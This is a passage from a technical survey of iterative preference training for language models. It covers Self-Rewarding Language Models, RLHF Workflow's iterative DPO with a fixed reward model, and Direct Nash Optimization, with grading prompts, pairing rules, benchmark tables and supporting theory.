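At the start of each round, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts modeled on eight examples. A filter removes near-duplicates and prompts of unsuitable length or wording. The policy then writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times, with some randomness. The team averages the three scores because a single grading is noisy.

The answer with the highest average score is labeled chosen and the one with the lowest is labeled rejected. If the two averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. The team then trained the policy on these pairs using DPO with β = 0.1. To decide when to stop, they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the checkpoint's answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous one.

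The method makes twelve judge calls per prompt, but all of them happen between training runs. Yuan and colleagues point out that this takes less compute than calling a judge during reinforcement learning, as direct-RLAIF does.

The first round produced 3,964 preference pairs and the second 6,942. According to the ICML version, the first round used about 5,000 prompts and later rounds 15,000, so the share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from about 79% to 46%. A prompt yields no pair when all four answers have the same average score or when the gradings are unusable. The share most likely fell because M2's answers scored close together near the top of the five-point scale, which left the judge little room to separate them.

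Even the pairs that are kept can differ very little. In a published example from the first round, the prompt asks for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Both answers list the same eight tips, with two in a different order. The preferred answer names three editing apps and ends with a short summary, and the rejected one does neither.

"Self-rewarding" describes who labels the pairs, and several other jobs went to people or to other models:

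| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Example answers for the first fine-tuning | People, through Open Assistant |
| Rankings that filtered the seed gradings | People, through Open Assistant |
| New prompts for each round | Llama 2-Chat 70B, fixed |
| Answers to those prompts | The policy |
| Grades for those answers | The policy |
| Choice of when to stop each training run | Claude 2 |
| Most of the evaluation | GPT-4 |

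The prompt writer is the easiest of these to replace. Yuan and colleagues had M1, M2 and M3 write new prompts from examples, and all three succeeded in 30 out of 30 cases, although M2 and M3 tended to go on and answer their own prompts. Claude 2's role matters more because it is a second judge from outside the loop. It chose among checkpoints using the prompt format from AlpacaEval, the test that later measured the gains. A loop with no outside model would need another stopping rule.

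### The grading prompt

The prompt asks for a score built up one point at a time. An answer earns a point for each of these:

1. It is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements in a useful way, whether or not it reads like the work of an AI assistant.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
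5. It fits the user's question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous.

The model first justifies its total score in up to 100 words and then gives the score. The prompt also tells the judge to use web search, which the model could not do. That instruction is left over from an earlier prompt that Yuan and colleagues adapted.

The earlier prompt used much the same criteria, but as a multiple-choice question in which the judge picked the best fit from five descriptions, ranging from bad to perfect. With the additive prompt, the SFT baseline ranked 65.1% of answer pairs the same way people had. With the multiple-choice prompt, the figure was 26.6%, far worse than chance. Tied scores may account for some of the shortfall, since they cannot reproduce a human ranking. But the rank correlation was also negative (−0.18, against 0.25 for the additive prompt), so the judge had some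 tendency to prefer the answers that people liked less.

Yuan and colleagues think the additive version works better because it splits one hard judgment into several easier ones. The two prompts also differ in wording, so the format may not explain the whole improvement. Lee and colleagues mostly saw differences of one or two points between prompts, but their judge was much more capable and compared two answers side by side. A weak judge that scores one answer at a time seems to be far more sensitive to the prompt, so it makes sense to test several prompts against a few hundred human rankings before starting a loop with such a judge.

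### Which parts of the recipe mattered

The loop worked much less well without the seed gradings. Yuan and colleagues reran it from a model that had not been trained on them. That model did not always follow the scoring format, and when it did, it usually gave a score of 4. From the same number of prompts, the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, about a seventh and a sixteenth of the numbers in the main run. The resulting models still beat the SFT baseline, but they lagged well behind M2 and M3, and the gap widened with each round. The comparison does not separate the effect of better labels from the effect of having more of them.

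"Self-Rewarding Language Models" also tested a simpler kind of self-training without rejected answers. It added 11,254 of the model's answers that had scored a perfect 5 to the supervised fine-tuning data and tuned their weight. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%, so the extra data didn't improve it. One reason may be that a perfect score was a poor guide to quality, as the judge's test results below suggest. Another may be that DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, which is still there even when the chosen answer is mediocre.

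*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which modifies the recipe, makes a similar comparison. Its re-run of the original method scored 19.69% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the grader, against 7.33% for a baseline trained only on positive examples. The re-run peaked after four iterations.

### What the loop gained

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 256 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a disagreement between the two verdicts counted as a tie. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, while M3 won 47.7% of its comparisons with M2 and lost 12.5%. The table shows the other main results.

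| Measure | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Wins and losses against the SFT baseline | – | 30.5% / 30.9% | 49.2% / 14.5% | 62.5% / 9.8% |
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, coding and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
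| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.0% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The AlpacaEval score doubled in two rounds. For comparison, Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same base model with more than a million human annotations, scored 13.87%, and Claude 2 scored 17.19%. All of these models are long out of date, but the size of the gain from about 11,000 self-labelled pairs still matters. It is less clear how much of that gain reflects better answers, because the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the same rounds.

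The ICML version reports a further round, which took the win rate to 22.97%. The successive gains were 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the team expected the improvement to stop. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares several authors, attributes this rapid saturation to training that improves the answers without directly improving the judging.

The original team also checked GPT-4's verdicts against their own. Three of them compared each model's answers with the SFT baseline's on 50 of the test prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided each pair. Each model in the series beat the baseline by more than the one before, as in GPT-4's verdicts. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, and the raters had designed the method.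 They may also have shared GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

Self-Rewarding training improved scores on most AlpacaEval topics, but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. On MT-Bench's reasoning questions, M3 scored 4.80, below the SFT baseline's 5.30, though each category has only ten questions. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning to learn from.

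Scores on seven of the nine older benchmarks also fell in both rounds, including GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and Natural Questions, a test of factual recall on which M1 got 35.5% and M3 31.9%. The other two barely moved. Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly maintained, and add that several of the tests measure which option the model gives the highest probability, which is far from what the loop trains. Each drop is small, but seven scores falling twice in a row looks like a real decline. On GSM8K, M3 still finished seven points above the SFT baseline, because adding the seed gradings had raised the score by nearly ten.

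Self-grading may be a poor way to teach a model mathematics. In a later experiment, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen 3 models answer GSM8K questions, judge their own answers without seeing the solutions, and train with DPO to prefer the answers they accepted. The share of answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the true solutions to choose the pairs instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate was not inflated, so the model's own labels were the problem.

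Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer without reasoning first. With reasoning allowed, 76% to 88% of the answers were correct before training, and the judge overestimated accuracy by only 9 to 13 points because there were few wrong answers to mistake for correct ones. Zhou also found a partial fix, which was to make the judge commit to its own solution before using the candidate's. That judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for one that was only told to recompute the problem.

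### Did the judge improve?

The case for self-rewarding rests on the grader getting better as the policy does. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the held-out Open Assistant answers, where they could compare the model's scores with human rankings:

| Agreement with human rankings | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs put in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with every answer in the same order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
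| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

Pairwise agreement rose by 16.6 points, of which 13.6 came from the seed gradings, before the loop began, and 3.0 from the two rounds of self-rewarding. Because the test set is small, each percentage in the first row has a standard error of one to two points, so neither round's gain is convincing by itself. The rank correlation rose more clearly, and in both rounds, so the model's grading probably did improve slightly. Even a small improvement is interesting, because no new grading examples entered the training after M1. The team's explanation is that better instruction-following carried over to the grading task.

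The third row shows a weaker result. Answers that M3 gave full marks were the human favourite 43% of the time, compared with about 35% for answers picked at random, given an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt.

These figures are also a weak guide to the labels inside the loop, where the judge compares answers from a single policy rather than from different people. The most accurate judge also does not always train the best policy, as Lee and colleagues' results suggested. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports the same for successive checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter judge.

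Yuan and colleagues did not run a comparison in which M1 keeps grading while the policy continues to train. Without it, we can't tell how much of M3's gain came from a better judge and how much from a second round of new preference pairs.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also compares a frozen judge with one that keeps learning, but in a different system. One model invents tasks, a second answers them, and a separate reward model scores the answers for reinforcement learning. With 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, the frozen-judge version kept pace for three iterations and then stopped improving, while the learning-judge version improved for all ten. The learning-judge version finished 1.66 points ahead on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points ahead on open-ended ones (an average of 20.81 against 16.37).

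If Self-Rewarding behaves the same way, two or three rounds would have been too few for an improving judge to matter much. The evidence from *J-Zero* supports updating the judge, but not letting it learn from its own verdicts. Chu and colleagues avoided that because they thought it would reinforce the judge's biases. They instead trained the judge on pairs whose order they could assume from how the answers were made, for instance preferring an answer assembled from solved sub-questions to one written in a single attempt. These labels were unreliable at first. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with that preference in only 21.1% of cases in the first iteration, but in 70% to 80% later on.

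*SPARK* (2025) stays closer to the original idea by using one model as both policy and judge. It draws the judge's training examples from reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, so the judge learns from an outside standard.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof covers a different self-rewarding loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model gives it, with no grading prompt. An update counts as failed when the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. A model that became confidently wrong would pass this test, so the theorem explains why such a loop settles down but does not show whether its answers get better.

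## RLHF Workflow: iterative DPO against a trained reward model

RLHF Workflow grades responses with a separate reward model that stays fixed. This avoids the risk that a policy grading itself will drift along with its own mistakes, but it also means that the judge never improves. Dong and colleagues, at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, wrote the recipe so that others could reproduce it. Anthropic and Meta had already reported gains from repeated rounds of RLHF, but they used PPO and kept much of their data and training detail private. The new recipe used DPO, public data and no new human labels.

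RLHF Workflow had two forerunners. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed RLHF with offline data, online data and a mixture of the two, and derived an iterative form of DPO from the theory. Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, then ran iterative preference training with PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% for the resulting model, which suggested that even a very small judge could work for iterative training if its own training data were varied enough.

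The reward model is trained on old preference data, so iterating adds no new information about human preferences. To explain why iteration still helps, Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy, since recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. If so, the reward model can apply the old preferences to new answers, and the policy learns more from the resulting labels than from the old pairs directly.

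### A reward model in place of people

The judge is a standard reward model. It is Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with a final layer that outputs a single score, and it was trained for one epoch.

The judge's training data came from ten public datasets totalling about 849,000 pairs. People supplied the preferences for about 273,000 of them, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and pairs of Reddit comments ranked by votes. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labelled the other 576,000 (68%), so the judge learned mostly from AI feedback, even though the recipe has "human feedback" in its name. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, makes up 40% of the total. GPT-4 models also grade the chat benchmarks, so the judge may have learned some of the graders' preferences.

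Dong and colleagues compared this scalar model with two alternatives. One was the same Llama model, prompted to judge without any extra training. The other was a pairwise preference model, which reads both answers and predicts which is better. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to output the letter of the better answer, A or B, and randomised the order to reduce position bias. The prediction comes from the probabilities of the two letters, as in RLAIF. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, along with that of UltraRM-13B, an older reward model based on Llama 2.

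| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 93.6% | 44.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraRM-13B, scalar | 96.4% | 55.5% | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, scalar | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, pairwise | 98.3% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 94.7% |

The trained judges did much better than the prompted model, which scored below chance on the trick questions in Chat Hard, but they still got about a third of those questions wrong. The pairwise model was clearly better than the scalar one only on Reasoning, which covers maths and code.

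Dong and colleagues nevertheless used the scalar model in the loop. It can rank eight answers with eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. A knockout tournament would need fewer comparisons but would be more complicated to run. Answers also grew longer and longer in early runs, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score. Since accuracy was similar outside Reasoning, the team judged the scalar model good enough and left a fuller comparison for later.

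Prompted judges have improved since then. The small Qwen 3 model that Jayarao and colleagues tested did better than both of these trained judges on Reasoning and on the trick questions when it reasoned before judging. A scalar model still takes far less compute to run, because it processes each answer once and generates no text.

### The loop, step by step

The policy started as the pretrained Llama 3 8B. Dong and colleagues did their own supervised fine-tuning, with one epoch on nine public instruction datasets, so that every stage would be open. The loop then ran as follows:

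1. Start with the SFT model as the policy and an empty collection of preference pairs.
2. Take 20,000 new prompts. The policy answers each one several times, half of them at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
3. Score every answer with the reward model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two are identical, drop the pair.
4. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds.
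5. Run DPO on the collection, with the original SFT model as the reference model in every round.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

Three rounds used up 60,000 prompts. At the end, the algorithm calls for keeping whichever round's policy does best on a validation set.

DPO ran for two epochs with β = 0.1, a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, with warmup over the first 3% of training and cosine decay after that. Answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The published settings are two pairs per device and eight gradient accumulation steps, so a batch size of 128 implies eight GPUs.

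The description of step 5 does not make clear which pairs each round used. In the theoretical version, every round restarts from the SFT model and trains on all pairs so far. To save time, Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy. They say this used the same data in a different order, halved the training time and did not hurt performance. Restarting each time would mean training on 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in all. Continuing and training only on each round's new pairs would come to 60,000, which is half. So each round probably trained only on its own 20,000 new pairs.

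The choice of prompts probably helped the reward model judge answers. Five of the six prompt sources, including UltraFeedback, are also among its training datasets, so it had probably seen many of the prompts before, although with other models' answers. Its scores are likely to be less reliable on prompts from a new field, such as law or medicine, so it would help to check them against some human judgments before running the loop there.

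The number of answers per prompt is also unclear. Dong and colleagues say that they used best-of-8 sampling, but also that each round generated 20,000 × 16 answers. Both could be true if they sampled eight answers at each temperature. The public code, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF*, does not resolve this. Its worked example samples four answers per prompt at a single temperature of 1.0, then pairs the best with the worst and keeps the initial model as the reference. A later version of the instructions, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Online RLHF*, also uses four.

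Sampling sixteen answers per prompt instead of eight affects compute more than it affects the pairs. Over three rounds, eight answers per prompt come to 480,000 answers and sixteen come to 960,000. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations with two answers, 2.1 with four, 2.8 with eight and 3.5 with sixteen, so each doubling widens the gap by less than the one before. The reward model's errors are also concentrated in the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, since an answer can rank first partly because the model overrates it.

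### Why best against worst

Dong and colleagues justify the pairing with the reinforcement learning trade-off between exploiting what the learner already knows and exploring what it doesn't. In the theoretical algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, two policies produce the two answers in each pair. The main policy, which exploits, is the best policy according to all the comparisons so far, with the usual KL penalty. The second policy, called the enhancer, explores. It is chosen to produce answers whose comparison with the main policy's would be most informative, while staying fairly close to the main policy.

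In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of d features of an answer, and the learner has to estimate the weights. If the answers in past pairs differed mostly in length, those pairs give a good estimate of the weight on length but a poor one of the weight on, say, politeness. A new pair that differs in politeness is then more informative than another that differs in length. The enhancer may move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies.

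With this kind of exploration, the theorem gives an upper limit on the data needed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it reads

```
rounds:                  about d
comparisons per round:   about d / ε²
```

After that many rounds, at least one of the policies comes within ε of the best possible score on the KL-penalised objective. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, this takes about 10 rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same total, d²/ε², when it lists this method beside later ones.

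The practical recipe departs from this theory in several ways, the most serious being the source of the preference labels. The theorem assumes noisy labels that follow true human preferences, but in practice one fixed reward model provides the labels, so even a perfect learner would converge on that model's preferences.

The enhancer also has to be approximated, because nobody knows how to compute the uncertainty exactly for a large neural network. Researchers instead use simpler methods to make the two answers differ. Anthropic took its two policies from different points in training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Another option is to pair an ordinary answer with the best of n sampled answers. This keeps the enhancer close to the main policy, because picking the best of n makes any particular answer at most n times as likely, which limits the KL divergence to log n,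 or about 2.1 for eight answers.

Dong and colleagues also replaced the ordinary answer with the worst of the n. They argue that this maximises the difference between the two policies, is usually more efficient in practice and keeps the same guarantee. But a wide reward gap indicates a confident judgement, whereas the theory requires pairs whose order the learner cannot yet predict. After a round or two, the policy may already rank many of the wide-gap pairs correctly, and DPO makes only small updates on those. Best against worst is better understood as a way to get clear labels than as exploration in the theoretical sense.

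Finally, the theorem would give little information about a run of three rounds. A scoring head on Llama 3 8B takes 4,096 numbers as input, and if these were the features, the theorem would allow for thousands of rounds.

Later theory suggests that the enhancer may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop with no deliberate exploration. In each round, the current policy gives one answer and the reference model the other, and the learner fits its preference model to all the verdicts so far and uses it without adjustment. The total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows only as log T. The previous bound for the same general kind of preferences grew as √T, which is about 32 after 1,000 rounds, against about 7 for log T. In the paper's simulations, the greedy method did as well as the more elaborate ones, within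 statistical error.

Wu and colleagues explain that greedy sampling can work because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted policy from the DPO derivation can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times more or less likely than the reference model does. The policy therefore never rules out anything the reference model might write, and ordinary sampling keeps exploring. But the same factor multiplies their bound, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so they don't show that greedy sampling works quickly at the settings Dong and colleagues used.

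Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks an easier question: how soon the learned reward ranks the truly best answer first, regardless of the rest of the policy. For greedy online training, including an exact form of online DPO, the total loss on this measure stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds are run. For offline training on answers from the reference model, the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. This favours offline training, provided the answers come from the model that training starts from.

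Kang's proof assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats every other by some minimum margin. Real answers often break this condition, as the two nearly identical lists of photo tips from Self-Rewarding do. Both analyses also assume that the learner can represent the true preferences and fit them exactly, which no DPO run does.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is easier to relax. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye et al., 2024) treats training as a game between two language models and looks for a policy that the judge prefers to any competitor. The judge doesn't have to assign scores, so the method could use a pairwise model directly, even one that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. RLHF Workflow had a pairwise model that was better on reasoning, but its training loop never used it.

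### What the runs showed

The table compares the three stages of the team's model with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta built from the same pretrained model.

| Measure | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 10.2% | 22.5% | 31.3% | 22.9% |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 | 8.16 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 20.6% |
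| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 74.2% | 79.8% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.7% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| ARC (school science) | 61.4% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 59.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.4% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 43.9% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 61.6% |
| MBPP (coding) | 62.3% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 61.1% |

The length-controlled win rate tripled, and the model beat Meta's on all three chat tests. It also narrowly beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 scored 30.2%, but GPT-4 did better on Arena-Hard (37.9%) and MT-Bench (9.18). All of these models are long out of date. The split result shows how much a claim to have matched a larger model can depend on the test.

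Offline DPO, which used no fresh pairs, produced 12.3 of the 21.1 points gained on AlpacaEval. The remaining 8.8 points are usually cited from this work as evidence that iteration helps, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of iteration. The offline baseline trained on Nectar, a public set of other models' answers, for one epoch instead of two, so the two runs differed in prompts, judge, answers and amount of training as well as in how fresh the data were. A cleaner test would use the same reward model to label the SFT model's own answers to 60,000 prompts, then train on them once.

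Scores on the older benchmarks did not decline steadily as they did in Self-Rewarding. Maths, science and TruthfulQA scores rose, and the two coding scores slipped slightly (the drop on HumanEval was one problem out of 164). Dong and colleagues think the model acquired these abilities in pretraining and SFT, and that the loop only helped it use them. This is plausible because the preference dataset was small. The two recipes also started from different base models, and the judge's training data here included maths and code, so the difference in results may have more than one cause.

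A second series of models shows how the gains built up. The later instructions list the results of three rounds starting from a better SFT model:

| Test | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 41.1% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% |
| GSM8K | 83.4% | 85.3% | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| ARC | 60.0% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 53.9% | 59.6% | 63.3% | 64.7% |
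| HumanEval | 66.5% | 63.4% | 67.1% | 68.3% |

The first round produced at least half of the improvement on every test except HumanEval. Stronger SFT raised the MATH score before preference training by 11 points, but the final length-controlled win rate was 31.3%, against 30.9% for the first released model. The stronger SFT seems to have helped with maths but made no difference to the chat score.

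Dong and colleagues report that their model's score rose from 31.3% to 37.2% under a different configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo grader, one they say agrees better with people. The model card, *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*, lists the 37.2% in a table where the other models' scores match those from the original configuration, which overstates the new model's score relative to theirs by about six points. The card also describes the released model as closer to a more concise variant than to the main one, so anyone who downloads it to check the published scores may get different results.

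Some runs scored much higher than the presented model, reaching 44.8% on AlpacaEval and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but their scores on academic benchmarks dropped significantly. Dong and colleagues chose which model to present by having people read answers to randomly selected prompts, rather than relying on benchmark scores alone.

In a sample answer to the question of what gremolata is, the offline model wrote one paragraph about the Italian garnish. The iterative model gave a numbered list of ingredients, optional additions and instructions for making it. Dong and colleagues say that the added detail and formatting were key to the higher win rates. Some readers would find the second answer more useful, but the two differ more in style than in knowledge.

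### Swapping the reward model

Dong and colleagues reran the three-round loop with UltraRM-13B in place of their own reward model and changed nothing else. The length-controlled win rate fell from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the 22.5% of the offline DPO baseline, which made a single pass over an existing set of preference pairs. The Arena-Hard score fell less, from 29.1% to 24.3%, and still beat offline DPO.

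UltraRM-13B scored close to chance on RewardBench's safety section and not much better on reasoning. It also preferred long answers more strongly than the team's own reward model did, and the policy trained with it wrote the longest answers in the comparison. Adding a length penalty to the team's model made answers shorter. Dong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM-13B gave poor signals on reasoning tasks, for example by favouring code with many comments. But the academic scores fell by at most about two points, which is too little to support that explanation strongly. The two reward models differ in base model, size and training data, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these made the difference.

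The run with UltraRM-13B had a lower training loss than the run with the better judge, but performed worse. The loss was probably lower because UltraRM-13B's preferences were simpler and more consistent, so the policy learned them more easily. Training loss is therefore not a reliable measure of the judge's quality, which has to be checked separately on answers sampled from the policy.

### From chat to maths

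The group's later work has moved towards tasks with checkable answers. In February 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) kept the loop but removed the reward model, and used rules to score answers to maths problems. They sampled several answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and ran iterative DPO as before. They also tested a simpler method, RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best answers and ignores the rest. RLHFlow published the average accuracy on five maths tests:

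| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.9% |
| RAFT | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.0% |
| PPO | 51.8% |
| SFT only | 44.4% |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 51.8% |

Iterative DPO improved the base model by 13 points without a neural judge, but PPO improved it by 18. DPO caught up with PPO only when it started with an SFT stage, an advantage the PPO run did not have. Iterative DPO's small lead over RAFT suggests that training on rejected answers helps, as it did in Self-Rewarding, though two of the five tests have 40 problems or fewer, so gaps of a few points are uncertain.

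When a rule replaces the judge, the policy cannot earn more reward by writing longer or better-formatted answers, which removes the main doubt about the chat results. However, the loop then works only on tasks that a program can check. The group's *Reinforce-Ada* (October 2025) continues in this direction with an adaptive sampling method for reinforcement learning. The code for the original chat recipe received no commits in the year to June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* index.

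## Building the preference pairs for one round, with a worked example

Every round requires the same decisions: which prompts to use, how many answers to sample, how to score them, how far apart two scores must be for the answers to form a pair, and whether to add answers from a stronger model or pairs from earlier rounds. The teams behind the three recipes chose differently, but they mostly tested whole recipes. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) at the software company Synopsys tested many of these decisions separately by rebuilding a fourth recipe, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), and varying its parts.

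### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, designed the method at Microsoft Research for judges with circular preferences, which fixed scores cannot represent. DNO therefore defines the reward r(y) of an answer as the chance that the judge prefers it to a fresh answer from the current policy. Each round aims for a policy tilted towards answers that win often:

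```
next policy(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/η ) / Z
```

This is the tilted policy from the DPO derivation, with the current policy p as the reference model and η in place of β. In theory, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

The practical version estimates the win rates by having a strong judge score a few answers, then trains with ordinary DPO. DPO treats every pair as a certain win. In the exact method, win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two rewards differ by at most 1 and the target win probability is at most σ(1), about 73%. Rosset and colleagues reduce this mismatch by rescaling the rewards and using only pairs with a clear score gap. The result is a form of iterative DPO, and Tsai and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees do not carry over to it.

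One round of their version works as follows:

1. Take a third of the 63,967 prompts in UltraFeedback, so that each prompt yields new answers in only one round.
2. Sample five answers from the policy and add a teacher answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. Have GPT-4o score all six answers in one call, from 0 to 6, using an additive rubric much like the one in Self-Rewarding.
4. Treat every answer that scores 5 or 6 as a possible chosen answer, and pair it with every answer at least two points lower. One point is enough when the policy's answer beats the teacher's.
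5. Add old pairs, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
6. Train for one epoch with DPO at β = 0.1, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.

Tsai and colleagues ran the experiments in the second half of 2024. The table gives length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts against GPT-4o instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are not comparable with those of the other recipes.

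| Policy and training judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7% | 37.4% | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large 2 | 6.8% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

With GPT-4o as judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 41.4% on the same test. GPT-4o also judged the test, so part of the gain may reflect a preference for answers like its own. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

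### Prompts and the number of answers

Many teams reuse the prompts from supervised fine-tuning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing so for a family of Japanese and English models, with only one new set of safety prompts added. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes reusing 60,850 fine-tuning prompts.

It may help to train only on prompts whose answers get similar scores. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, took five answers to each prompt from different models, scored them from 0 to 9 and measured how much the scores varied. Training on prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less gave the best results, with a lead of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. He and colleagues suggest that models learn more from small differences between competent answers than from obvious errors. Even at a variance of 1.5, the best and worst of five normally distributed scores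 differ by nearly three points on average.

The number of answers sampled per prompt mattered little in the DNO experiments. Win rates were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2% with one, three, five and seven samples from the policy. The five-sample run had about ten times as many pairs as the single-sample run (68,524 against 6,733) but showed no measurable gain. A single sample was enough because it could always be compared with a teacher answer. Without a teacher answer, a round needs at least two samples per prompt, and more if many of them tie.

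Sampling far more answers can make results worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, scored up to 400 answers per prompt with a reward model. When they paired the best answer with the worst, results for Llama 3 8B Instruct declined as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. Of the 21 ways they tried to choose a pair from 200 answers, the most reliable was to pair an answer about two standard deviations above the mean reward with one about two standard deviations below it. This gave the same Llama model 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about three points more than pairing the best with the worst. The worst of 200 answers may be so bad that the policy learns little from rejecting it.

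As a practical fix, Xiao and colleagues take the chosen answer from all the samples and the rejected one from a random five. This reached 49.1% with 400 samples, but another team had already reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with only five. Four or five answers are a sensible default, and the LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM teams both used four. With so few answers, pairing the best with the worst is unlikely to select an extreme failure.

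### Scoring the answers

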